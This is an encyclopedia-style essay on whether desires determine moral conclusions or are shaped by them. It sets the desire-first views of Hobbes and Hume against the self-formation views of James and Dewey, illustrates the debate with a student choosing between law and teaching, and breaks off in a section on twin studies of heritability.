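# Value judgments and the formation of a self: do desires determine moral conclusions, or are they shaped by them?

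## What is the dispute about desires and moral judgment?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether desires come before moral judgments or partly follow from them. The desire-first view, whose classic sources are Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) and David Hume (1711–1776), starts from the desires and interests people already have. Its defenders argue that one can work out from these what a person has reason to do, and through that what morality can require of her. The American pragmatists William James (1842–1910) and John Dewey (1859–1952) put forward the self-formation view, which holds that people's inborn tendencies are too indefinite to settle so much. On this view, people make their wants definite by adopting purposes and principles on reflection, and in doing so they partly form the person who will have those wants.

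Suppose Lena, a student with a strong wish for regard, a quick temper and deep attachments to the people around her, must choose between becoming a courtroom lawyer in a distant city and teaching in her home town. Either career would offer her regard, though from different people, and an outlet for her temper. Either would also mean giving up some attachments, since moving would take her away from the people she loves and staying would keep her from people she might have come to love. What should she consider when deciding?

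### The terms

A native drive, which Dewey called an "impulse", is an unlearned tendency to act, such as hunger, curiosity or anger, that does not by itself set a definite goal. A desire is a disposition to pursue some definite thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates how a drive becomes a desire with a newborn who at first cries from hunger, without any goal. Once the child notices that crying brings a feeding and cries in order to be fed, it has a desire. Dewey used "desire" more narrowly, for a goal that a person has adopted after appraising it, which is closer to what most people would call an intention or a plan.

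An interest is a lasting, organised concern that coordinates several desires. If Lena came to care about justice, that interest would connect her wishes to win a particular case, read an old judgment closely, and be known for honesty. This differs from "interest" in the everyday sense of what benefits a person, which people can knowingly act against.

A value judgment is a judgment that something is worth wanting, doing or being, rather than a report that one wants it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream judges nothing, and on Dewey's account she still makes no value judgment when she says that she likes ice cream. She makes one when she finds the freezer empty and decides whether ice cream is worth a trip to the shop. Likewise, Lena could accept the report "I want people to admire me" and reject the value judgment "the admiration of strangers is worth leaving home for."

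A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake and not only as a means. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), showed how to find one by repeatedly asking why. A man exercises because he wants health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume concluded that some things must be desirable on their own account, or the chain of reasons would never end. A person can have many final ends and need not have a supreme goal above the rest. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that any such goal exists. He thought that happiness does not consist in the repose of a satisfied mind, and that a man can no more live without desires than without his senses.

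Practical reason is the use of reason to decide how to act, while theoretical reason is its use to decide what to believe. Lena uses theoretical reason when she estimates how many young advocates find work in the city, and practical reason when she decides whether to go. Much of the dispute is about whether practical reason can do anything besides find means to ends a person already has.

### The desire-first view

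In the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes held that a man calls good whatever he desires and evil whatever he hates, and that nothing in the objects themselves supplies a common rule of good and evil. Morality then has to come from what people want, and he tried to derive it from that in later chapters. People are roughly equal in strength and wit and often want the same things, so without a power over them all they fall into a war of each against each. But they also fear death, want the means of a comfortable life, and hope to get them by work. People with these passions can work out by reason the terms for living together, which are to seek peace where there is hope of it, to give up the right to everything if others do the same, and to keep their agreements. Hobbes never appeals to a value that people do not already have a motive to care about.

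Hume's version concerns the powers of reason more than the meaning of "good". In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason discovers facts and connections of cause and effect, but can neither start nor stop an action without a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike). He considers a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end. Even then, he thinks the fault lies in the belief.

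In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator the sentiment of approval. Unlike Hobbes, he did not think that an action is right whenever the agent wants to do it. Nero knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother Agrippina, but he lacked the feeling that observers have, so their condemnation rests on their own sentiment rather than his. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* warns that scholars still argue heatedly about what he intended by such claims.) The fact that reason cannot condemn a desire also does not imply that the desire gives its owner a reason to act, though later philosophers took that further step. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, held that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could move her, given her desires and other motives.

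The modern form of the view is less crude than its critics sometimes suppose. Piper (1985) rejects it but outlines it fairly in *Two Conceptions of the Self*. On this view, a person uses reason to make her desires consistent, rank them, and schedule their satisfaction, taking probability and time into account. The desires need not be selfish, since someone can want the common good and work for it even when doing so leaves her worse off. They also include second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Lena may want regard and also want to be the kind of person who can do without it.

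One attraction of starting from desires is that they are familiar, so the account needs no mysterious values. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that an objective value would have to resemble one of Plato's Forms, so that merely knowing it would both direct people and motivate them, whatever else they wanted. He called such things "queer" and thought none existed. Hume had already made a similar complaint about opponents who derived morality from reason alone. He said that the obscure metaphysics was all on their side, while he was asking a plain factual question about which actions win approval.

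Mackie's argument against objective values is weaker than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* reports that most philosophers now think he set far too strong a requirement for objective values, which could exist without motivating everyone who grasps them. Dewey also rejected Plato's Forms. He denied that values exist outside human practice and wanted to test value judgments by the experience of acting on them. So Mackie's argument may count against Plato, but it gives no reason to prefer Hume to Dewey.

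The view's other attraction is that it explains why reasons move people. The belief that an antibiotic cures an infection will not by itself get anyone to swallow it. Moral judgments are different, because people who judge that they ought to keep a promise usually feel at least some pull towards keeping it. If reasons come from desires, the pull needs no further explanation. The same idea accounts for the fact that two people may both believe that they have a duty to give to famine relief, while only one of them feels any inclination to write a cheque. (Opponents reply that the two may differ in their other beliefs, or that a competing motive holds one of them back.)

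The Humean view explains less well why people's motivation usually changes when their moral judgment does. Suppose Lena plans to keep a promise, then decides that helping a stranger matters more. Ordinarily, she will become motivated to help the stranger instead. A desire for her neighbours' good opinion might explain why she was going to keep the promise, but it would be a coincidence if that desire changed to match her judgment whenever she changed her mind. Followers of Hume have therefore looked for special desires, or deep features of human psychology, that would make motivation follow judgment so reliably. The view that value judgments reshape desires offers a shorter explanation, if they really do reshape them, which is partly a matter for experiment.

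### The self-formation view

Dewey starts from the idea that a drive has no settled meaning of its own. A tiger's anger may simply be attack or defence, but a human being's anger, he wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), turns into sullenness, irritation, murderous revenge or blazing indignation, depending on how other people respond to it. Lena's quick temper could therefore develop into several quite different traits.

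Dewey did not conclude from this that anybody can become anything. He rejected the doctrine of innate ideas, but he also rejected the picture of the mind as passive wax, because native activities are evident in any child. He regarded the belief that people can remake their habits by willpower alone as a kind of magical thinking.

In the weakest plausible form of the view, drives limit what a person can become. Without her temper and her wish for regard, Lena might never become an advocate. Within those limits, though, more than one personality is still possible for her, a personality being a stable organisation of drives, desires and principles. Which one she develops depends partly on the purposes and principles she adopts on reflection, and upbringing, custom and luck may account for most of the rest. Dewey accepted that every deliberation relies on something the person simply holds dear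 at the time, even if she may come to question it later.

Even this modest claim conflicts with the desire-first view. Defenders of that view can accept that desires change, and even that judgments help change them. But they cannot accept that Lena's desires on the day of the choice leave the right answer open, and that a purpose she adopts that day can help settle it without merely deriving its force from a desire she already had. If Lena's existing desires always favour one option, the self-formation view is only a claim about developmental psychology and does not contradict Hobbes or Hume.

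### Cause, justification and motivation

People on both sides often shift between three questions: what causes people's desires, what justifies a moral conclusion, and what moves a person to act on it.

Explaining how a desire arose does not settle whether it justifies pursuing its object. Hobbes thought that people are born with only a few appetites, such as the appetite for food, and that the rest come from experience. This puts him closer to Dewey on the causes of desire than one would expect, yet he still made desire the measure of good. Likewise, if Lena's wish for regard turned out to have begun with her parents' praise for every school prize, she would still have to ask whether regard is worth pursuing. Piper imagines someone whose deepest desire is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. Having this desire does not show that it makes sense for him to be guided by it. A follower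 of Hume can answer that justification has to stop somewhere, as it did with the man who hates pain. Piper agrees, but objects that we are satisfied when it stops at friendship and not when it stops at howling. Both cases involve a desire, so the mere presence of a desire cannot explain the difference.

Motivation is also distinct from justification. Michael Smith and Peter Railton, two contemporary philosophers, accept Hume's claim that belief never motivates without a desire, but they also hold that some moral judgments are literally true. A person may have an excellent case for a moral conclusion and, through dejection or weakness of will, feel no urge to act on it. To get from "only desires move people" to "only desires justify", one needs a further premise, such as that nothing counts as a reason for Lena unless it could move her as she now is. Williams offered a premise of roughly that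 kind, but one can reject it without disputing Hume's psychology.

Even if every action needs a desire to motivate it, a judgment may have caused that desire, as some of Hume's critics maintain. Suppose Lena comes to believe that she ought to keep a promise. The belief gives rise to a wish to keep it, and the two together move her to act. Hume would suspect that the belief had this influence because of an earlier passion, which is a fair suspicion, but he would have to justify it.

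### What Lena should consult

On the desire-first view, Lena should correct the beliefs her desires rest on and then consult those desires. She should consider how much she wants regard and from whom, how badly she would miss her family, and how likely each career is to give her what she wants. If she longs for the courtroom because she imagines that advocates argue all day, and she learns that in the city they mostly draft documents, the longing ought to fade, much as Hume's longing for a fruit would cease once someone convinced him that it tasted bad. Her second-order desires also count. So does her temper, though not as the enemy of reason, because what people popularly call reason is, for Hume, a calm passion that takes a wide and distant view. When Lena holds her temper in front of a judge for the sake of her career, one desire is outweighing another.

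On the self-formation view, she should do all of this and then also ask what her drives would become in each life and which of the resulting people is worth being. In court, her temper might harden into contempt for opponents or settle into indignation on behalf of clients. In a classroom, she would have to turn it into something else. Her wish for regard may not yet be definite enough to favour the esteem of a city's lawyers over that of a town's parents, and she will make it definite partly by choosing. Dewey would have advised her to treat her answer as a hypothesis and test it by living with the results. This is sensible advice, but the choice will have changed the person who judges the results, so after ten years as a lawyer, Lena will probably think well of the profession.

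The desire-first philosopher can reply that Lena needs some standard for comparing the two people she might become. If she uses what she wants now, her present desires have decided the matter after all. If she sets them aside, it is hard to see why she should prefer one of these people to the other.

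## How can a judgment of value form a self?

### James on choosing a character

William James thought that people who face decisions as weighty as Lena's are choosing what kind of person to become, more than what to do. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he wrote that a man who debates whether to commit a crime, enter a profession or marry for money is choosing among several "equally possible future Characters". Lena's choice would then be between two people she could become, even if she treats it as a comparison of salaries, colleagues and train fares.

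The remark comes near the end of a chapter in which James argues that the mind selects at every level. Each sense organ responds to only some movements, attention drops most of what the senses deliver, and four men who make the same tour of Europe remember different things, one the costumes and statues, another the prices and drains. In ethics, he distinguishes two kinds of effort. Sometimes a person already knows which of her interests ranks highest and needs only the strength to serve it, as Lena does when she stays in to revise on a warm evening. At other times several interests feel equally pressing, and she has to make what James considers the greatest ethical effort, deciding which of them will rank highest.

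He used the point against the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who had argued for determinism on the ground that a person with a fixed character can react in only one way to given circumstances. James replied that at critical moments the character itself seems to be in question. But Schopenhauer could grant that it seems so to Lena and still maintain that her existing character will settle which future she picks. James has described how such choices feel, which does not refute determinism. The self-formation view can do without a refutation, because a process may have causes throughout and still leave a person's desires more definite than it found them. (How many characters Lena's native drives really leave open is a question for psychology.)

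A more serious gap is that if several of Lena's interests are equally strong, their strength can neither explain nor justify her choice among them. James compared the mind to a sculptor, who deserves the credit for extracting one statue from a block that contained a thousand others. But a sculptor has his taste before he starts carving, whereas Lena's taste is part of the material she is choosing from. James does not explain here how she could choose well. His theory of obligation, published a year later, starts from the demands people actually make, so it is little help to someone deciding what to demand. Dewey wrote much more about how such a choice proceeds.

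### From native drive to new desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey noticed that children move constantly, whether or not they are trying to get anything. He therefore saw no need to explain why people act at all, whereas many theories hold that a person acts to get something she lacks and then rests. Dewey wanted to explain why people's activity takes one direction rather than another. Other people's responses to behavior such as crying and anger do much to determine that direction. Parents who respond selectively to a child's cries change what she asks for as well as how she asks, while responding to every cry alike makes her desires multiply without regard to anyone else.

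Habit shapes how a drive is usually expressed. A small child will eat nearly anything, and her society turns this hunger into a liking for certain foods on certain occasions and a disgust at others. Dewey developed the idea in the *Ethics*, a textbook he wrote with James Hayden Tufts (1908; largely rewritten in 1932), where he argued that a habit is more than a tendency to repeat an act, since it also affects what a person wants, what she is sensitive to and what she is able to think about. Sinclair (2026), in *Growth, Education and Cosmopolitan Identity*, gives the example of someone who is often late and becomes an unpunctual person. Suppose Lena's teachers enjoyed her outbursts in school debates and rewarded them. Her temper might by now have become a habit of arguing to win, so that she notices the weak point in a friend's story before she notices that the friend is upset.

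People rarely examine a habit that works. They deliberate when one fails because the usual means have run out, circumstances have changed, or people with different customs have to get along. As a student, Lena could argue all day and still eat supper with her family. Once she graduates, the best place for arguing is several hundred miles from her family, so two habits that coexisted for years now conflict.

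She then tries out the alternatives in imagination, which Dewey called a dramatic rehearsal. Its advantage over a real trial is that Lena can take back an imagined move to the city. According to *Human Nature and Conduct*, she reacts in the present to what she imagines, rather than adding up the pleasure each life would bring. When she pictures a courtroom, or a kitchen she visits twice a year, the picture pleases or dismays her much as the real thing would. Dewey thought an intelligent person could learn about her own character from these reactions. If Lena notices that she always imagines the verdict and never the client, she has learned something about the sort of regard she wants.

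Rehearsal can change the goal as well as the route to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly, so she decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. A follower of Hume will see nothing new in this, since the woman feared injury all along and that fear has outweighed her wish to see the lake. Dewey accepted this but denied that the weights of such attitudes are fixed before deliberation.

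Suppose a man has always cared more about a suit's price and durability than its style, but now needs one for interviews that should lead to a much better-paid job. He may give more weight to style because it will impress the interviewers. He may expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and choose a suit for that future taste. Or he may decide that durability hardly matters, since he will wear the suit once and cannot predict what he will like afterwards. On Dewey's view, he has to assign new weights because his old ones suited his old life. The example supports Dewey less than it seems to, because the man's wish for the job explains why he would dress to impress, and a general wish to be satisfied later would explain why he allows for a future taste. But it does show that nobody could work out his decision from a list of his previous priorities.

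This account rests on a distinction between valuing and evaluating, which Dewey also called "prizing" and "appraising". To value something is to like or dislike it in a way that involves a tendency to act. One can do this without any idea of what one is doing, as when an infant turns towards a voice. To evaluate something is to make a value judgment about it, based on what getting it requires and what else will follow. Suppose a woman who cannot digest lactose eats ice cream out of habit and keeps getting stomach aches. When she discovers the cause, she considers giving up ice cream, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and imagines what each would be like. She chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes as good and the pills would be a nuisance. Her evaluation has produced a new valuing, which has a different object and which she has reasons for.

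Dewey would say that she has a desire, in his narrower sense of the word, only at this last stage. If a desire is by definition the result of an evaluation, then it is trivially true that evaluations produce desires, and Hume could agree. But Dewey also held that appraisal changes what people like and pursue in the ordinary sense, which does conflict with the desire-first view. He thought that the woman comes to want ordinary ice cream less, and that a critic who points out features of a painting can change what a viewer enjoys in it.

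Dewey treated a value judgment as a prediction that one will value the consequences of acting in a certain way. Acting on the judgment tests the prediction, and a disappointing result may start the process again, leading the person to revise the judgment or her whole view of the problem, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when the treatment fails. If Lena is miserable in the city, she may conclude that she should have taught. She may also conclude that she misdescribed her wish, calling it a longing for regard when it was a longing to be useful to somebody.

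### Choosing a self

Deliberation can put the self in question when the goal is not already settled. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey contrasts someone who has decided to take a walk and is comparing paths with a man who must decide whether to walk at all or to stay with a friend whom long confinement has made peevish and dull. The man's two options differ in kind, and he cannot treat them as larger and smaller amounts of one thing. An investor choosing between a bond and a stock can calculate because he has already settled, by habit or earlier reflection, that he is to be an investor, but a person choosing between careers has no such settled point to calculate from. Dewey wrote that what is at stake in any serious deliberation is "what kind of person one is to become".

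The 1932 *Ethics* contains a fuller account of how this happens, which Steven Levine reconstructs as a loop in his chapter of Frega and Levine's *John Dewey's Ethical Theory* (2020). A person's habits determine which options strike her as attractive or urgent before she thinks about them. When her habits conflict, she thinks and then chooses. Acting on the choice strengthens some habits and weakens others, which changes what will attract her next time. Every choice therefore reveals her existing self and helps form her future one. If Lena becomes a trial lawyer and spends her days finding holes in testimony, she will get quicker at finding them, and she will also come to see witnesses in terms of the holes their testimony might have.

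Levine adds that Dewey rejected the idea of a self that is separate from its motives and pushed by each in turn. Dewey defined an interest as a union, in action, of a person with some object. Someone who claims an interest in music but never plays it, listens to it or talks about it has no such interest. By the same reasoning, calling a man kind describes how he responds to people in trouble, not a force inside him that moves him to help. Objects that would excite a miser mean nothing to a generous person, because what each has cared about has made them different people.

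This describes character better than the picture of inner pushes does, but a follower of Hume can accept most of it. If a desire is a disposition to pursue some definite thing, then a settled way of responding to people in trouble is a desire or a bundle of desires, and the Humean need not think of it as an inner push. The real disagreement is over whether reflection can add something new to the loop, as Dewey thought, or only passes on what earlier desires have put in, as a Humean thinks.

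James thought that a man's conduct at a single decisive moment fixes what he will become. Dewey replied, in effect, that crucial decisions can do little more than reveal the accumulated force of trivial ones, and that even the most momentous choice only sets up a disposition, which the person must keep applying and readjusting in conditions she did not foresee. Dewey's view is more plausible. Boarding a train will not make Lena a contemptuous lawyer, but she might become one by correcting junior colleagues in front of clients, week after week, and finding that nobody objects.

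### The argument from hardening

One proposal is that Lena should treat all these changes as further consequences, estimate how satisfied each future self would be, and choose the more satisfied one. Dewey attacked this proposal, which he took to be the utilitarian theory of deliberation, in *Human Nature and Conduct*. Some of his objections are practical. Future pleasures depend on a person's state and circumstances at the time, and both can change for reasons unrelated to her present choice. For example, a hungry man may look forward to a dinner that arrives when he is full. Dewey also complained that the proposal directs people's attention to their own feelings, when in healthy deliberation they attend to the situation.

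Better forecasts might answer those objections, but not the one he put in two questions. A sympathetic person who calculates in this way counts other people's pain as a loss to himself, because it distresses him. Why should he not harden himself, so that their pain no longer counts? Why not go further and cultivate cruelty, so that their pain becomes a gain?

Suppose that Lena could win a case by humiliating a frightened witness, and that winning would bring her 10 units of satisfaction. As she is now, the witness's distress would subtract 15, leaving her at −5, so she does better to refrain and stay at 0. If she became indifferent to such distress, she would keep all 10, and if she came to enjoy it, she might get 15. Subtracting 4 units for the effort and discomfort of becoming indifferent, or 8 for those of becoming cruel, leaves her with 6 or 7, and both are better than refraining.

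Let S(a, c) be the satisfaction that an act a brings to a person with character c. Ordinary calculation holds c fixed and finds the act with the highest S. But Lena can partly change her character, so a consistent calculator should also vary c and find the act and character that together maximize S(a, c) - K(c), where K(c) is the satisfaction lost in acquiring that character. If keeping her sympathy would lose her more satisfaction than getting rid of it, she should get rid of it.

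Hardly any sympathetic person would accept this advice, even if someone guaranteed the figures, because she would object to becoming the kind of person who would be pleased with the result. Dewey concluded that a person's estimate of future joys and sorrows is mostly a projection of what pleases and annoys him now, and that it reveals more about his present character than about the future. A man absorbed in a scheme barely notices harm to others, whereas a considerate man looks out for it and gives it great weight, sometimes so much that he shrinks from measures that would help them.

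The argument refutes the view that a person should choose whatever will leave her most satisfied. It does not refute a utilitarian who counts everyone's pain equally, because the witness suffers just as much after Lena has stopped minding. Dewey thought that the nineteenth-century utilitarians had better aims than their psychology implied. In his reading, their impossible calculus belonged to a reform movement that was really trying to develop people with wide sympathies, so they too were choosing a type of character while they claimed to be calculating.

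The argument also doesn't refute the better versions of the desire-first view. Lena wants the witness not to suffer, which is different from wanting to be free of distress about it. Hardening herself would remove her distress without helping the witness, so her present desire already gives her a reason to refuse. Her second-order desire to remain a decent person gives her another. A follower of Hume can therefore welcome Dewey's conclusion that deliberation depends on present attitudes rather than future satisfactions. To establish the self-formation view, Dewey also needs cases in which present attitudes are too indefinite or too much in conflict to settle the choice. The choice between the two careers may be such a case, but the choice to harden oneself is not, at least for anyone who is already sympathetic.

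### Can experience refute a judgment that changes the judge?

Dewey's own experimental test has a similar difficulty, because Lena will judge the results after ten years as an advocate have changed her. Ten years of teaching would have changed her too, and she might then have valued the results of teaching just as much. If acting on a judgment tends to make a person agree with it, her later agreement is weak evidence that the judgment was right. On Dewey's account, her character also affects which consequences she notices, so the problem begins before she judges the results.

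Sinclair applies Dewey's theory to a case drawn from his own life as a philosopher teaching abroad. A teacher joins an international liberal arts programme and discovers that his training was one-sided. His interest in philosophy widens into an interest in what Sinclair calls global philosophy. Sinclair regards this as growth, and he may well be right, but the change shaped the person who is judging it. A colleague who went home after a year with her old idea of philosophy intact might be just as sure that she had avoided diluting it.

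The objection would succeed if value judgments remade people completely, but they do not. Dewey insisted that habits resist conscious decisions, so experience can still show a judgment to be wrong. A man may judge that solitude is the best life, move to a remote cottage and be wretched there for years. In making that judgment he predicted that he would value the result, but his conviction has not changed his feelings enough to make the prediction true. Many value judgments fail in this way, so the test is not empty. Dewey had three ways to address the hard cases, in which the person does change enough to approve.

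One way to test a value judgment is to look at consequences beyond those the person was aiming at. Some of these are facts that do not depend on how she feels. If Lena becomes a barrister to keep innocent people out of prison, she can count how many of her clients go to prison. *Human Nature and Conduct* recommends comparing earlier judgments with actual outcomes and working out how much of the difference came from faults in one's own disposition. Lena could write down before she leaves what would count as failure, such as losing touch with her brother, and read the page ten years later. She would then know whether she had lost touch with him, but not whether it mattered, because the older Lena might find the younger one's worries sentimental, and it is not obvious which of them should decide.

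Dewey also tests a choice by whether conflict returns. A real solution, according to *Human Nature and Conduct*, unites a person's competing habits and drives in one course of action. A false one hides the conflict or lets one strong drive suppress the others, and later events expose it. If Lena stifles her attachments, they are likely to come back as loneliness or resentment of her clients. The test works well when a drive has been suppressed but badly when it has withered away, because a man who has lost his sympathy has no inner conflict left to reveal the loss. Nor can Dewey treat every return of conflict as proof of a bad choice, because he also held that fresh conflicts are sure to arise however wise the decision was. He gave no rule for telling the conflicts that expose a bad choice from those that changing circumstances bring to everybody. He even conceded that perhaps the chief penalty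 of an evil choice is that the wrongdoer grows less and less able to detect such signs.

Other people can detect them for him. This is the best of the three replies, because the witness whom Lena humiliates will go on complaining however comfortable Lena has become. Dewey thought that other people's claims on us, and their approval and disapproval of our conduct, are sources of moral evidence, and that neither reduces to what the agent desires. These sources are fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his view some complaints are unreasonable, some disapproval is merely hidebound, and some regrets only reflect an old habit, but that people must also test their suspicion that a particular reaction is mistaken in one of these ways. People also choose their company, so a ruthless advocate may find that all her friends are ruthless advocates. Dewey saw the danger most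 clearly in the powerful, who easily mistake what they want for what is right and lose touch with what others need. His remedy was a community in which everyone can be heard, so that no one's own reactions settle the matter.

These replies also suggest a better argument against hardening than the one Dewey gave. Céline Henne, another contributor to Frega and Levine's volume, shows that by 1932 he treated sympathy chiefly as a way of finding out how a situation looks to the people in it and giving their interests their proper weight, and no longer as the direct motive of moral action. A person who hardens herself therefore damages her means of discovering her mistake. Growing more sympathetic does not have this defect, so the two changes are not equivalent, even if each produces someone who is pleased with it. Dewey could condemn hardening for this reason without first finding out how the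 hardened person feels.

The argument still assumes that Lena ought to find out about other people's suffering. A hardened person will reply that she has just stopped collecting information she does not need. Levine acknowledges that Dewey offered no freestanding philosophical proof that people should care about others for their own sake, only a pragmatic justification. Levine suggests that even selfish people can draw on the memory of once caring about a family or some other group. Others can appeal to that memory, though the appeal may fail.

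Dewey sometimes wrote as if growth could serve as the standard. In the 1932 *Ethics*, he preferred a self that keeps reaching out to new demands and relationships over one that is content with its existing habits. Levine reports that the philosopher Axel Honneth sees an unresolved conflict here, because Dewey refused to base morality on a single supreme good yet seems to treat growth as one. Levine thinks a correct understanding of growth removes the conflict. Whoever is right about the text, growth faces a dilemma under the experimental test. If the preference for growth is itself a hypothesis, the people who confirm it will be those who have grown, so the test is circular again. If it is not a hypothesis, Dewey has at least one value that experience cannot overturn.

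Growth might in any case not help Lena choose between her two careers. Either one could widen her sympathies and bring her critics worth listening to, and neither would have to leave her in conflict with herself. She could end up glad of whichever she chose, but her gladness would not be evidence against the life she turned down.

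## Do a person's native drives leave open who that person becomes?

Lena can choose between two future selves only if both are open to her. If her inborn tendencies had already settled what she would come to want, deliberating would only be a way of finding that out. James and Dewey thought that native drives underdetermine personality, meaning that a person's drives are compatible with several personalities, much as many curves can pass through the same two points on a graph.

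### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says that human nature is open could mean any of these:

- **Plurality:** several consistent personalities fit the same native drives.
- **Neutrality:** nothing about the drives makes one of those personalities better than another.
- **Arbitrariness:** nothing at all makes one of them better than another.

Even if a person's native drives are compatible with several personalities, those personalities may not be equally good for her. A sailor can digest biscuit and salt beef, and live on them for months, with or without lemons. But without lemons he will get scurvy, so facts about his body make one diet better than the other. Similarly, two personalities might both fit a person's drives even though one of them makes her ill or miserable.

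There can be reasons to become one kind of person rather than another even when a person's drives favour neither. Suppose Lena could satisfy her drives equally well by defending innocent people or by defrauding them, with as much regard, as many outlets for her temper and as many friends either way. Her drives would then not favour honesty, but the people she defrauded would have a complaint, and that is a reason to prefer the honest Lena.

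A sceptic could make neutrality true by definition by insisting that no fact makes anything better or worse until someone adds a value. On that view, even the fact that a diet causes scurvy would not by itself make the diet worse. The neutrality claim is more interesting if one grants, as nearly everyone does, that illness and misery count against a way of living.

The self-formation view requires plurality, and it requires neutrality at least some of the time. Otherwise, Lena could work out the answer from her drives alone. But the view fails if arbitrariness holds, because her reflection could not then reach a right or wrong answer.

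### Lena's eight combinations

Suppose Lena has three native drives, each of which can go in one of two directions. She can get regard from public standing or from being relied on by a few people. She can direct her anger at opponents or at obstacles, such as a bad law or a child's difficulty with fractions. She can attach herself to colleagues or to her family. The directions of her three drives can therefore combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

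Her circumstances make two pairings impossible. She can win public standing only in the city, so she cannot also have a life at home. And people who rely on her every day need her to keep the peace, which she cannot do while looking for opponents.

| Regard | Anger | Attachment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standing | Opponents | Colleagues | Combative trial lawyer |
| Public standing | Opponents | Family at home | Ruled out |
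| Public standing | Obstacles | Colleagues | Law reformer |
| Public standing | Obstacles | Family at home | Ruled out |
| Relied on by a few | Opponents | Colleagues | Ruled out |
| Relied on by a few | Opponents | Family at home | Ruled out |
| Relied on by a few | Obstacles | Colleagues | Lawyer in a small city practice |
| Relied on by a few | Obstacles | Family at home | Home-town teacher |

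Each restriction removes two combinations, and no combination breaks both, so four remain. Plurality is therefore true of Lena, but only just. One inflexible drive can leave only one option for each of the others. Of the four personalities, only the teacher stays attached to her family at home. If Lena could not transfer that attachment to anyone else, she would have to become the teacher, which would also settle where she gets regard and what she does with her temper. If she could be angry only with people, she would have to become the combative trial lawyer.

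The number four has no special significance, since a third source of regard would have given twelve combinations to start with. The restrictions depend on the world as well as on Lena. A busy court in her home town would restore some of the options that distance ruled out. In the model, the four remaining selves are equally easy for Lena to become, but some may suit her far better than others.

It also assumes that each drive goes in only one direction. James observed that the same man may be tender to his children and stern to the prisoners under his command. Dewey went further in *Human Nature and Conduct*, writing that any self can contain several inconsistent selves and that people often achieve consistency only by keeping their dispositions in watertight compartments. So Lena might fight opponents all week and be a patient aunt on Sundays. This makes more personalities possible but weakens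 the requirement that each one be consistent.

### James's rival selves

In his chapter on the consciousness of self in the *Principles*, James wrote that he would gladly be a wit, an athlete, a millionaire, an African explorer, a philosopher and a saint. But the millionaire's work would conflict with the saint's, and one man could hardly be both a philosopher and a lady-killer. James thought that a man might be able to become any of these at the outset of life, but that to become one he must more or less suppress the others.

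James noticed that the choice also changes what counts as failure. Having staked everything on being a psychologist, he was mortified when others knew more psychology than he did, but he was content to know no Greek. The second-best oarsman in the world may be ashamed of losing to one man, while a weakling who never tried to row feels no shame at all. James put this as a fraction:

self-esteem = success / pretensions

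If Lena aims at ten things and achieves six, her self-esteem is 0.6. If she stops caring about the four she missed, it rises to 1, although she has achieved nothing more. She can't use expected self-esteem to compare her possible selves impartially, because each self's score would have its own denominator. She could also get a perfect score by wanting very little. James understood the appeal of wanting less, and remarked on the relief people feel when they give up trying to be young or slender. But he thought only narrow and unsympathetic people could make a habit of disowning whatever they might lose.

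James still did not think the choice was arbitrary. He ranked the bodily self lowest, the social self higher, and the spiritual self, by which he meant a person's inner faculties and conscience, highest. He thought a man should care more for his friends and his honour than for his physical safety, and should give up even his friends and his life rather than lose his spiritual self.

James learned this ranking partly by finding out which selves he could keep, partly by direct ethical judgment, and partly by noticing that greed and vanity like his own disgusted him in other people. He did not derive it from the strength of people's drives. He thought that, left to himself, he would probably have indulged all his tendencies and taken a long time to see which should give way. So James accepted plurality and rejected arbitrariness, and his account of the ranking's sources fits neutrality fairly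 well. His evidence for the ranking is "a tolerably unanimous opinion", which he does not document. Even if he was right, the ranking would not help Lena much, since both of her careers offer her a social self and neither requires her to give up her conscience.

### Dewey on the plasticity of drives

James described rival selves but did not explain why the same inborn equipment should allow so many. Dewey's explanation was that human beings have many drives that interfere with one another, so people have to learn most useful actions. *Human Nature and Conduct* uses fear as an example. Fear may become cowardice, caution, reverence for superiors or respect for equals, and it may make one person believe superstitions and another distrust every story he hears. The result depends on how fear combines with other drives and on which outlets society provides or blocks. Dewey concluded that any impulse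 can become "almost any disposition".

Dewey also denied that fear and anger are separate forces. He thought that psychologists who explained a frightened act by an instinct of fear had only renamed it, as people once did when they explained suction by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. Fear of the dentist and fear of ghosts both involve shrinking and hesitation, but they have different objects and consequences. When aeroplanes began to drop bombs, people felt a new fear. Anger varies in the same way. A child who is angry with bigger playmates gets hit, while one who is angry with smaller ones learns to get his own way, and Dewey thought that these consequences become part of what the anger is like.

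If Dewey was right, turning Lena's anger from opponents to obstacles would change the anger itself. This makes plurality harder to state, because one can't say that the *same* drives fit several personalities if the drives change along with the personality. A defender of plurality can answer that the personalities still share a starting point, the infant's tendencies before anyone has responded to them.

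Dewey's examples show that fear takes different forms in different people, but not that any one person's fear could have taken all of those forms. Perhaps the coward and the cautious man were born with different temperaments, and each developed in the only way he could. To find out, one would have to compare people born with the same temperament.

### Inherited temperament

Identical twins come closest to this, since they share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other in some trait much more than fraternal twins do, researchers infer that genetic differences account for some of the variation in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the simplest formula:

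heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

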